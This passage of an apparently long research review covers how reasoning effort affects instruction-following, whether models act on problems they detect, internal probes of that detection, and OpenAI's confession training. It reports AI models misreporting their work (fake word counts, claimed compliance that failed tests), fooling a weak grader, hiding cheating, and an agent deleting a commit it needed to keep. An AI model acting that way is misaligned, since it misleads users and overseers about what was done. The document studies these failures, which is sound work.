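In the first, they made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop. On the 90 primary-school problems, the share of constraints it obeyed fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. The problems were the same throughout, so difficulty can't explain the decline. However, this is a very small model that was forced to keep reasoning after it had finished an easy problem. A stronger model that reasons for longer because a problem needs it may behave differently.

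In the second, they added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the constraint just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model could evidently have obeyed many of the constraints it had been breaking, since a reminder was enough. If correctness and compliance are independent, the share of responses that were both correct and compliant rose from about 31% to 38%, which would benefit a user who needs both.

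The reminder reduced accuracy more in smaller models. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 4.5 points of compliance but lost 9.3 points of accuracy, which on the same assumption slightly lowers the share of responses that are both compliant and correct. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B satisfied only slightly more of its constraints, up from 32.26% to 33.14%, while its accuracy fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair only for Qwen3-32B.

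Besides bringing the constraint closer to the answer, the reminder repeats it, which may signal that the constraint matters, and interrupts the model just as it is about to answer. Putting the reminder at the beginning of the trace instead would still repeat the constraint but leave it far from the answer. If that helped just as much, distance would not explain the benefit.

### Attention to the constraint

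A related explanation is that after reasoning, a model pays less attention to the constraint while writing its answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *When Thinking Fails*. They first ran 15 models on two tests, asking them either to follow the instructions directly or to think step by step about the constraints before answering. IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 longer instructions whose requirements can depend on one another.

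Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of all but one model on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The conference abstract of *When Thinking Fails* reports the same overall pattern across more than 20 models.

Most of these were ordinary models prompted to reason, not trained reasoning models. The losses were far smaller in the two comparisons that involved trained reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval when its thinking mode was turned on, and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval against 85.2% for the non-reasoning V3, and the two were level on ComplexBench. Much of the loss may therefore come from prompting models to reason when they haven't been trained to. Raising the effort setting of a reasoning model doesn't do that.

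To see where the models' attention went, Li and colleagues used the weights inside the network. Each time a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They had GPT-4o pick out the words in the prompt that state a constraint, and calculated

constraint attention = (sum of the weights on constraint tokens) ÷ (number of constraint tokens)

They averaged this over the network's attention heads and all the tokens of the answer, then subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it. The difference was usually positive, meaning that reasoning lowered attention to the constraint, and it was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse. The graphs for these results come from two of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

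The drop is weak evidence, because the measure falls whenever the text gets longer. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, giving each token 1%. If it then writes a 400-token trace and still spreads its attention evenly, each prompt token gets 0.2%. The measure has fallen by four fifths, even though the model still attends to each token of the constraint as much as to any other token. A trace may also restate the constraint, and the measure doesn't include attention to that copy.

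The larger drop in the failed cases is harder to dismiss, but it might be a result of the failure as well as a cause. For example, a model that adds a paragraph of commentary after a quotation will attend to other things while writing that commentary.

The same study also provides evidence against distance as the main cause. If it were, longer traces should do more harm, but Li and colleagues found that for most models, the correlation between trace length and the change in score that reasoning produced was close to zero. The two clearest negative correlations on IFEval, −0.18 and −0.16, were for the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so a weak effect may exist in models that write long traces.

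Li and colleagues read the responses by hand and found that reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual word requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It did harm when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added something helpful that the instruction ruled out. For example, a model might include an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

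They also tested whether models could correct these failures by checking their answers. After answering with reasoning, each model received its own trace and answer, had to state whether the answer met every constraint, and could then revise it. On IFEval this improved 11 of 14 models, though Llama-3.2-1B got worse. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it scored without reasoning. On ComplexBench, ten of the 14 models got worse, including DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 71.1% to 65.2%. An explicit check helps when the constraints are simple and the model is capable enough to verify them. When the requirements are complicated, revising can evidently make a good answer worse.

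### Reasoning on and off in the same model

A cleaner test changes only whether the model reasons. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval on models from two families, Qwen3 and Tencent's Hunyuan, with reasoning mode on and off. The model's weights and the user's prompt stayed the same, and the scoring program checked only the final answer for compliance. The table gives the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint, then the share whose result changed in each direction when reasoning was on.

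| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
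| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Every Qwen3 model did slightly worse with reasoning, by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, while three Hunyuan models did better and one stayed level. These differences are small for a test of 541 prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B, which fell the most, reasoning turned 64 responses from passing to failing and 45 from failing to passing. Tossing a coin for each of those 109 prompts would give a split at least that uneven about one time in 12. Because all the Qwen3 models got worse, a small real loss is likely in that family, but reasoning clearly doesn't cause one in general.

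The average changes were small, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or fail to pass in the Qwen3 models, and between 19% and 24% did in the Hunyuan models. Senthil Kumar found that the direction of the change depended on the kind of constraint.

| Group | Examples | Change in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Number of words, frequency of a letter, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 points |
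| Exact form | No commas, all lowercase, a fixed closing phrase, repeating the request word for word | −8.5 points |
| Other | JSON format, forbidden words, number of bullet points | +0.6 points |

Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the grouping itself partly produced the contrast in the table. Applying the same groups, unchanged, to Hunyuan was the real test. All four Hunyuan models improved on planning constraints, by 11 to 20 points, and got worse on exact-form ones, by 5 to 10 points. That is good evidence for the overall split, but weaker evidence for where each constraint belongs. Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps models wrap a response in quotation marks but can make them exceed word limits, whereas Senthil Kumar groups quotation marks with the constraints that reasoning hurts and word limits with those it helps.

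The split makes sense because a model can plan five sections or count letters in its trace and then copy the result into its answer. A ban on commas leaves little to plan, and one comma anywhere in the answer breaks the rule.

Answer length accounts for much of the loss on exact-form constraints, since longer answers have more chances to break them. When Senthil Kumar compared only answer pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30%, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6. Stricter length matching gave losses of about two points. The typical answer hardly changed in length, except in the smallest model, but a few answers became much longer.

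However, matching on length probably excludes some pairs in which reasoning caused the failure. A model that fails to repeat the user's request when told to writes a shorter answer because it broke the rule, and one that adds an unwanted explanation writes a longer answer for the same reason. Length therefore probably accounts for less of the loss than the matched figures imply.

These results also count against distance as a general explanation. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models obeyed exact-form constraints slightly more often when their traces were longer (a correlation of 0.18). Senthil Kumar also used a search-relevance model to score how closely each trace dealt with the relevant rule. Among planning constraints, the average score was highest in the 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a fail. So discussing a rule in the trace does not guarantee that the answer will obey it.

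Senthil Kumar also took prompts on which one mode passed and the other failed, and reran the failing mode after replacing part of the model's internal activity while it read the prompt with the matching part from the passing mode. At least one such replacement restored compliance in 52% of the exact-form cases and 31% of the planning cases. Many exact-form failures therefore depend on the model's state before it writes any trace, which doesn't fit an explanation based on length. These failures may also just be very fragile. In the cases that could be restored, more than three quarters of the replacements worked, with little difference between early and late layers, as one would expect if almost any disturbance could change the result. Random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison.

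### When more effort helps

Reasoning should help most when it is hard to work out what the instructions require. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Its tasks contain conflicting instructions with numbered priorities, and the model must follow the highest-priority instruction in each conflict. In the 427 coding tasks, the model writes a short program under 12 style instructions. One might require indentation with tabs, another with two spaces, and a third with four. The model passes only if the program works and follows every instruction that wins its conflict, about six per task.

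On these coding tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort, improving with each increase in effort. This is by far the largest effect of reasoning on compliance in these experiments, and it is the opposite of what a trade-off would produce.

The pattern was different for two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which did worse at low effort than with reasoning switched off, then recovered at medium and high effort. Zhang and colleagues found in the responses that, with reasoning off, the Claude models resolved each conflict openly in their replies before writing any code. At low effort they stopped doing so, and the short hidden trace did not make up for it. Comparing "off" with "low" can therefore mislead, because a model can still reason in its reply when its reasoning mode is off.

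Increasing one model's reasoning effort is also different from comparing models whose traces differ in length. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,000 tokens on a typical coding task and ranked first of the 13 models, while Qwen3.5-397B wrote about 7,000 and ranked ninth, with 41.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that the longer traces came mainly from repeated checking. The models that produced them drafted the code and then went through every instruction several times, usually without changing the final answer.

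The most recent results on reasoning effort come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 prompts that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. For the main score, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers each variant correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16. One category consists of strict instructions that require a model to suppress what it would naturally write. Averaged over 18 models, the score in this category rose by 28.5 points from low effort to the highest setting, the second-largest gain of the 20 categories.

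A score that requires all 16 responses to be correct magnifies small improvements. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right 61% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 85%. A gain of 28.5 points may therefore reflect an improvement of only a few percentage points per response. Those few points still matter a lot to someone who runs the same instruction thousands of times a day.

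The gains often required very little reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 reasoning tokens per prompt at low effort and 204 at its highest setting. Its score rose from 57.2% to 98.3% in the broader category of maths and rule-based tasks, which includes the constraint prompts. These results show that a brief check helps, but not what happens when a model reasons at much greater length. Some models gained almost nothing over the whole exam. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings, though it already wrote nearly 800 reasoning tokens per prompt at low effort.

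These results may differ from MathIF's because the models are reasoning about different things. In MathIF, a model uses its reasoning trace to solve a maths problem, and the ban on commas is a side condition. In the other two tests, most of the difficulty is in the instructions, so extra reasoning goes into understanding and checking them. The models are also more than a year of development apart, which could explain part of the difference. Varying the difficulty of the problem and of the constraint separately, in one current model, would show how much each matters.

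### Long agent tasks

If distance from an instruction matters, it should matter most for agents, which may take dozens of steps after reading their instructions. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on tests that included two sets of long tasks, Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to large software projects). Higher effort led to more steps as well as more thinking. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

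Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had another model label each step of the agents' work on a sample of tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models took more verification steps at high effort than at low effort, whether they passed the task at both levels or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. This is direct evidence that effort increases one form of self-monitoring. But Sonnet 5 added fewer checks on the tasks it failed, where it most needed them, and those checks didn't lead it to pass.

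Checking fails when the agent checks the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the external test. The model had passed at low effort. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. It verified more at maximum effort than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it needed to keep.

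Such reversals were common. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from "high" to "xhigh", it newly solved five Terminal-Bench tasks but failed eight it had solved at "high". But each model attempted each task only once per level, and an agent's results vary from run to run. In a smaller study with four runs per task, reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The two examples show how a careful agent can miss a requirement, but they don't establish that higher effort made this more likely.

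These results also don't show whether agents are more likely to break a rule they were given many steps earlier, because Sun and colleagues scored whether the task succeeded, not whether the agent still obeyed a rule given at the start. A direct test would give an agent a simple rule at the start, such as never editing a certain folder, and vary how many steps it takes before the rule first applies. Repeating the rule halfway through some of the runs would show whether the agent had forgotten it or was unable to follow it.

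An outside check can make up for some of what agents miss. Sun and colleagues tried starting each task at the lowest effort and repeating it at the highest only if the result failed an external test. This did as well as or better than always using the highest effort, for every model on every benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, at 17.4% lower cost. Part of the advantage comes from having two attempts, and the method needs a reliable test, which many real tasks lack.

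## Do models fail to notice a problem, or notice it and carry on?

Models do both, but in the case researchers have measured most closely, they more often notice the problem and carry on. When Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, answers a question that lacks necessary information, its reasoning trace more often than not contains a statement that something is missing. This is an override, meaning that the final answer doesn't account for a problem identified in the reasoning trace.

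A model that fails to notice a problem needs better monitoring, while one that notices it and carries on needs better control, meaning a different rule for acting on what it has detected. Researchers have to read the reasoning trace or examine the network's internal activity to determine which of these happened.

### The payphone problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, build their study around one school maths problem, which asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call. In the full version, the call costs $0.25 a minute for the first 16 minutes and $0.20 a minute after that, for a total of $8. Li and Gu removed the sentence that gives the initial rate, leaving only the later one, so the total can't be calculated. A reasoning model typically notices the missing rate within a few sentences, then assumes one and gives an exact price.

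To find out how common this is, they tested Qwen3 models on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in maths, history and graduate-level science. They then audited Qwen3-4B's responses to the unanswerable ones in two stages. First, another language model read the question and the trace, but not the final answer. It decided whether the trace explicitly identified a missing premise, an ambiguity or an inconsistency that ruled out a single supported answer. Hesitating or redoing a calculation did not count. Li and Gu then looked at the final answers that followed the traces with a diagnosis:

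override rate = diagnoses followed by an unsupported answer ÷ all diagnoses

Qwen3-4B diagnosed the problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions (78%) but answered 135 of those anyway (42.7%). Those 135 cases make up 63% of its failures to abstain. If the model had acted on every diagnosis, it would have abstained on about 80% of the unanswerable questions instead of 47%.

The other 19.6 points include failures to detect a gap, any runs that never reached a valid answer, and possibly runs where the model detected a gap without writing it down.

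### Where to draw the line

The split between misses and overrides depends on how strict the judge is. One question is about the cost of six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour, but it doesn't give the number or length of the sessions. In its trace, Qwen3-4B concluded that there wasn't enough information, but then reasoned that the answer was probably meant to be a number. It answered $750, which counted as an override. But the answer also included a note that the problem didn't specify the sessions, and that the figure assumed one hour a week. Some overrides are therefore less harmful than the term suggests, because the user can see that the figure is based on a guess.

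Another question asks for "its oscillation frequency" without identifying what "it" is. The trace contains a remark that the question didn't specify a system, but the model still chose one of the four options. The judge recorded no diagnosis. A more lenient judge would have counted this as an override, so the audit can err in either direction.

The therapy example also suggests why a model might carry on after noticing a problem. The model inferred that the person asking wanted a number, which is often true in a maths exercise. The same inference would be dangerous in a question about a drug dose.

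Interrupting a model partway through its trace is another way to check whether it noticed a problem but didn't act on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, did this with five open reasoning models on unanswerable maths problems. Some failed runs ended in an invented answer, while others looped until they reached the token limit. When interrupted, the model correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the looping runs and in a notable share of the runs with invented answers.

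In many of the failed runs, the model could also explain what was wrong with the question when asked. This is weaker evidence that it had detected the problem, because asking for an explanation told it that the question was unanswerable. The model answered "I don't know" at fewer of the stopping points in failed runs than in successful ones, and with lower confidence. Many failures may therefore fall between missing a problem and overriding it, with the model detecting the problem only weakly.

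Overrides also occur in larger models and in models that are not reasoning models. *CausalT5k* (2026), which tests whether models reject flawed causal claims, reports that five models identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases. In roughly half of all cases, they identified it and still gave an answer that ignored it. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest detection rate, at 91.2%, but overrode more than half of its diagnoses. Senthil Kumar's planning constraints showed a similar gap between discussing a rule and obeying it.

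### Ten training steps on one example

If the diagnosis is already there, a little training might be enough to make the model act on it. Li and Gu tested this with two copies of Qwen3-4B. They froze one copy and instructed it to answer if the question was answerable from the information given, and otherwise to abstain. The other copy received only the incomplete payphone problem. At each of ten training steps, it wrote 32 attempts, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the instructed copy. The difference between the copies at each token is

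D = Σ *p*(*v*) × log[*p*(*v*) ÷ *q*(*v*)]

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the copy in training gives to token *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the probability from the instructed copy. If the copies agree, D is zero. Suppose the copy in training gives 80% to a token that starts an assumption and 20% to one that starts an abstention, while the instructed copy gives 30% and 70%. D is then about 0.53, and training shifts probability towards abstaining. The training data contained no correct answer and no label saying that the problem was unanswerable.

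| Outcome on the 404 unanswerable questions | Before training | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | 190 (47.0%) | 348 (86.1%) |
| Override | 135 (33.4%) | 16 (4.0%) |
| Other failure | 79 (19.6%) | 40 (9.9%) |

Overrides fell from 42.7% of diagnoses to 15.2% after two training steps and 4.5% after ten. This drop accounts for three quarters of the improvement, and the rest came from a drop in other failures. The number of traces with a stated diagnosis also rose from 316 to 356, so the training changed what the model wrote about the problem as well as what it did about it.

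The gain came with a small drop in accuracy on the answerable questions, from 90.6% to 87.1%, or 12 fewer correct answers. Needless abstentions rose from none to 11, so nearly all of the loss came from extra caution rather than worse maths.

The model could have become more willing to abstain without getting better at detecting unanswerable questions, and that alone could explain these results. After training, its rates of justified and needless abstention give a d', a measure of how well it separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, of about 2.9. If the untrained model had the same d' and abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions, it would needlessly decline only about 0.1% of answerable ones, or fewer than one of the 340, and it actually declined none. The calculation is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that training mainly needed to change when the model abstains.

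Other ways of encouraging abstention also worked.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Training on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Training on 672 unanswerable questions | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

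The instruction alone closed much of the gap, which is further evidence that the untrained model could detect many of these problems. Training on the payphone problem worked about as well for Qwen3-8B, raising correct abstention from 47.8% to 85.9%. Qwen3-1.7B improved only from 53.5% to 64.1%, less than with the instruction in its prompt.

The gain depends heavily on the choice of training example. The payphone problem worked best of the 17 that Li and Gu tried on Qwen3-4B. Almost no gain came from two unanswerable problems on which the instructed and uninstructed copies hardly differed. Five short scenarios without any maths, such as an unspecified policy applied to an unnamed case, raised correct abstention to 76.7% on average.

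Missing information seems to make an example effective. When Li and Gu trained on a version of the payphone problem with the initial rate restored, correct abstention stayed at 45.8%. But training on another answerable problem, about picking apples, raised it to 60.9%, so the instructed copy evidently passes on some caution even when nothing is missing.

### Signals inside the network

A trace shows only what the model wrote, so researchers look for a diagnosis it may have left out by training a "probe", a small classifier that predicts something from the network's internal activity. Li and Gu trained probes on the original Qwen3-4B to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.957 across the network's layers. Without retraining, the same probes scored 0.955 on the model after its ten steps of training. The information was available before and after training,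 while the override rate fell almost tenfold.

Probes can pick up superficial cues, though. Deleting a sentence makes a question shorter and may leave an odd opening. The embodied question answering study found that wording alone could predict which questions were unanswerable. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) controlled for one such cue by matching the lengths of answerable and unanswerable school maths problems, and its probe still reached an AUROC of 0.80.

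Du and Hu's main experiments used maths and code questions with no possible answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction in the network's internal activity distinguished these from answerable questions before the model wrote anything, with an average AUROC of 0.939. Du and Hu then "steered" four models by adding or subtracting activity along that direction. In Mistral-7B, this changed whether the model treated a question as invalid more often than steering in a random direction did, by 33 to 44 percentage points. So the signal can influence behaviour, at least in that model. In Qwen3-14B, steering worked for code but not for maths, and it had weaker effects on questions about a written passage.

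Reasoning models also carry information about whether their answers are right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. The probes transferred poorly between subjects. One trained on school maths scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it had not found a general signal of correctness.

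They found that probes predicted the correctness of final answers better in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model. If training on long traces had erased the information needed for self-monitoring, we would expect the opposite. The two models share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test.

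A probe may detect a signal that plays no part in the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong value in an earlier step of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were no better than chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong. When the researchers had the model recalculate the wrong value, the probes flagged errors much less often, but accuracy hardly improved.

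Goel and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B solved 12.8% of the problems without planted errors when reasoning was on and 29.1% when it was off. The same model solved 90.6% of Li and Gu's answerable questions with reasoning on, so the lower score seems more likely to come from a problem with the set-up than from reasoning itself.

### How a signal can lose

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest how a model can carry a warning signal and answer anyway. They studied ten models just before the first token of the response, when the network has given every possible token a score. They calculated

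margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer rather than abstain. The margin's sign matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. Because the margin is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, Nguyen and colleagues could measure how much each part contributed. The parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining tend to act later, and often do not change the margin's sign.

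Moderately strengthening the parts that favour abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it mostly moved the threshold for abstaining. A classifier that read the contributions separately did better than the margin (AUROC 0.864 against 0.782), so adding the contributions together loses some information about whether the question is answerable. These results concern models that begin their answer immediately. In a long trace, the later signals might still influence whether the model abstains.

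In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each chosen answer as its confidence. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained less on questions where its original confidence was higher, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Because the first round had no option to abstain, the recorded confidence can't be a by-product of the decision to abstain.

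To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so steering changed how often the model answered much more than how accurately it did so.

However, the steering may have changed more than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it partly represents the inclination to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule for acting on it. But their measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, and Gemma chooses the most probable option, so the 67% partly measures the abstention it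 is meant to explain. The models also answered without long reasoning, so it is unclear whether confidence controls abstention in the same way after a long trace.

### What rechecking does

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "wait, let me check", but most of the checks leave the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or moved from one correct form to another, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

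These figures make rechecking look less useful than it is, because most of a strong model's first answers are right and a good check should confirm them. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and its final answer 83% of the time, rechecking corrects 15% of its wrong first answers, after subtracting any right answers it spoils. That is a poor result for so much text, but much higher than 2%. Kang and colleagues also count only what follows the first complete answer, so they miss slips that a model corrects before that.

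They then trained two ordinary models on traces with different numbers of reflections. Training on traces cut at the sixth candidate answer gave about four points more accuracy than training on traces cut at the first. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Training on text with a lot of checking can therefore make a model more skilled without making it much better at catching its mistakes.

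Much of the rechecking is also unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues stopped models as soon as a probe predicted with enough confidence that an intermediate answer was right, which saved up to 24% of tokens without lowering accuracy. The models had information they could have used to stop, but they carried on. Stopping early requires care, because *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that forcing an immediate answer fails on nearly half of the problems where the answer is already recoverable from the partial trace. Interrupted traces could therefore also understate what a model has worked out.

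### Problems that models miss

Models sometimes fail to notice a problem. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), researchers edited models' reasoning traces and tested whether the models could tell. A range of reasoning models detected the edits with only modest accuracy, and only after a warning that someone might have made changes. They were no better at detecting edits to their own traces than to those of other models, so they seem to have been looking for odd reasoning in general rather than recognizing their own work.

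Larger models can miss problems too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B responded almost identically to sources with valid statistics and sources with impossible ones. Turning reasoning on made no difference.

Internal signals may also weaken as problems get harder. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan et al., 2025) compared measures such as the spread of a model's token probabilities with another model's ratings of each reasoning step. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two correlated reasonably well on school maths but much less on harder problems.

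Li and Gu's training is unlikely to fix failures like these. It teaches a model to behave as it already would if instructed to abstain, so it can help only with problems the model detects when given that instruction.

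## Do models report that they broke their instructions?

Models often report breaking an instruction when asked for a detailed account, but not reliably enough for users to depend on it. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to write honest reports admitted most of its violations. Ordinary models that cheated in the UK government's security tests did not consistently admit it when asked. Honest reports matter most when a model notes a problem in its trace but overrides it, because many users read only the answer.

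### What a confession contains

After a model answers, a developer can ask it for a confession, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write confessions. In a system message, the developer asks the model to list every explicit or implicit requirement that its answer should have met, assess whether the answer met each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A confession therefore requires all three kinds of self-monitoring: flagging uncertainty, checking constraints and noticing violations.

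In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its trace that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if the counts were right. In its confession, it marked the requirement as broken and wrote that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

### Why the confession has its own reward

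During training, the reward for the main answer combines correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. An admission of failure might lower that reward, so OpenAI doesn't let the confession or its score affect it. A separate reward model scores only the confession, based on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties.

Suppose an answer earns one point if it fools its grader, a confession earns one point if its judge considers it accurate, and the judge accepts false denials as accurate 30% of the time.

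| | Admits the violation | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 2 points | 1.3 points on average |
| An admission cancels the point for the answer | 1 point | 1.3 points on average |

If a model's answer and its report on that answer are rewarded separately, the model earns more reward by admitting a violation whenever the judge catches some denials, but if one reward covers both, it earns more by denying the violation. OpenAI doesn't need to know in advance which answers broke the rules, but it does assume that a true account is easier to write convincingly than a false one.

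OpenAI tested this assumption by having a weak model judge both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to fool the weak judge about its answers, which scored higher with that judge but lower with a stronger one. Over the same period, it earned its confession reward by confessing more accurately rather than by fooling the judge, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

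### What the 4.4% and the 74% measure

OpenAI evaluated the trained model on tests that differed from its training tasks and were meant to provoke it into scheming, cheating, breaking instructions or making up facts. For each test, a judge decided whether the confession described the misbehaviour that the test targeted, so a model that had cheated got no credit for admitting only to a poor tone.

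The best-known result is that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases, averaged across the tests. Those are 4.4% of all cases, including the ones in which the model did nothing wrong. OpenAI's researchers also report a confession rate of at least 74% on average, which is the share of violations that the model admitted. The two figures are related by

unreported violations = violation rate × (1 − confession rate)

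A model can reach 4.4% in very different ways, as three imaginary models with 1,000 cases each show.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 44 | 169 | 440 |
| Violations admitted | 0 | 125 | 396 |
| Unreported violations, as a share of all cases | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Confession rate | 0% | 74% | 90% |

Model C never reports a violation, yet its rate of unreported violations is 4.4% because it rarely breaks a rule. Model D matches both of OpenAI's figures, although averages over several tests may not fit together this neatly. OpenAI calls an unreported violation a "false negative", which can be confusing because a false-negative rate is normally the share of violations that a detector misses. By that definition, the rate would be up to 26%, not 4.4%.

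The 4.4% measures how often users will get a bad answer without a warning, but the 74% is the better measure of self-monitoring. Neither figure penalizes false confessions, so a model that confessed to everything would score perfectly on both. On some of OpenAI's tests, false confessions became slightly more common after training. This may be because the judge used in training tended to favor longer reports, which contain more sentences that could be mistaken for an admission.

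### Violations the model hid and violations it missed

According to OpenAI, when the trained model didn't confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to recognize its mistake. The researchers found no case in which it deliberately left out a violation, nor did they find one when they later checked the model from before confession training.

The missed violations therefore look like monitoring failures, but a model that detected a violation and didn't mention it in its output would look the same.

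An admission also doesn't prove that the model knew about the violation while it was answering. To write a confession, the model has to compare its answer with each requirement, and it may find the mistake only then. The letter is an unusually clear case because the model's doubt appears in its reasoning trace. Confessions remained effective when the model answered without a reasoning trace, which suggests that it detects many violations during this later check. One could test this by giving the same answers to a fresh copy of the model and asking it for the same report. If the copy found as many violations, the confessions would reflect careful checking rather than special knowledge of how the model produced the answer.

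### More honest, or more thorough?

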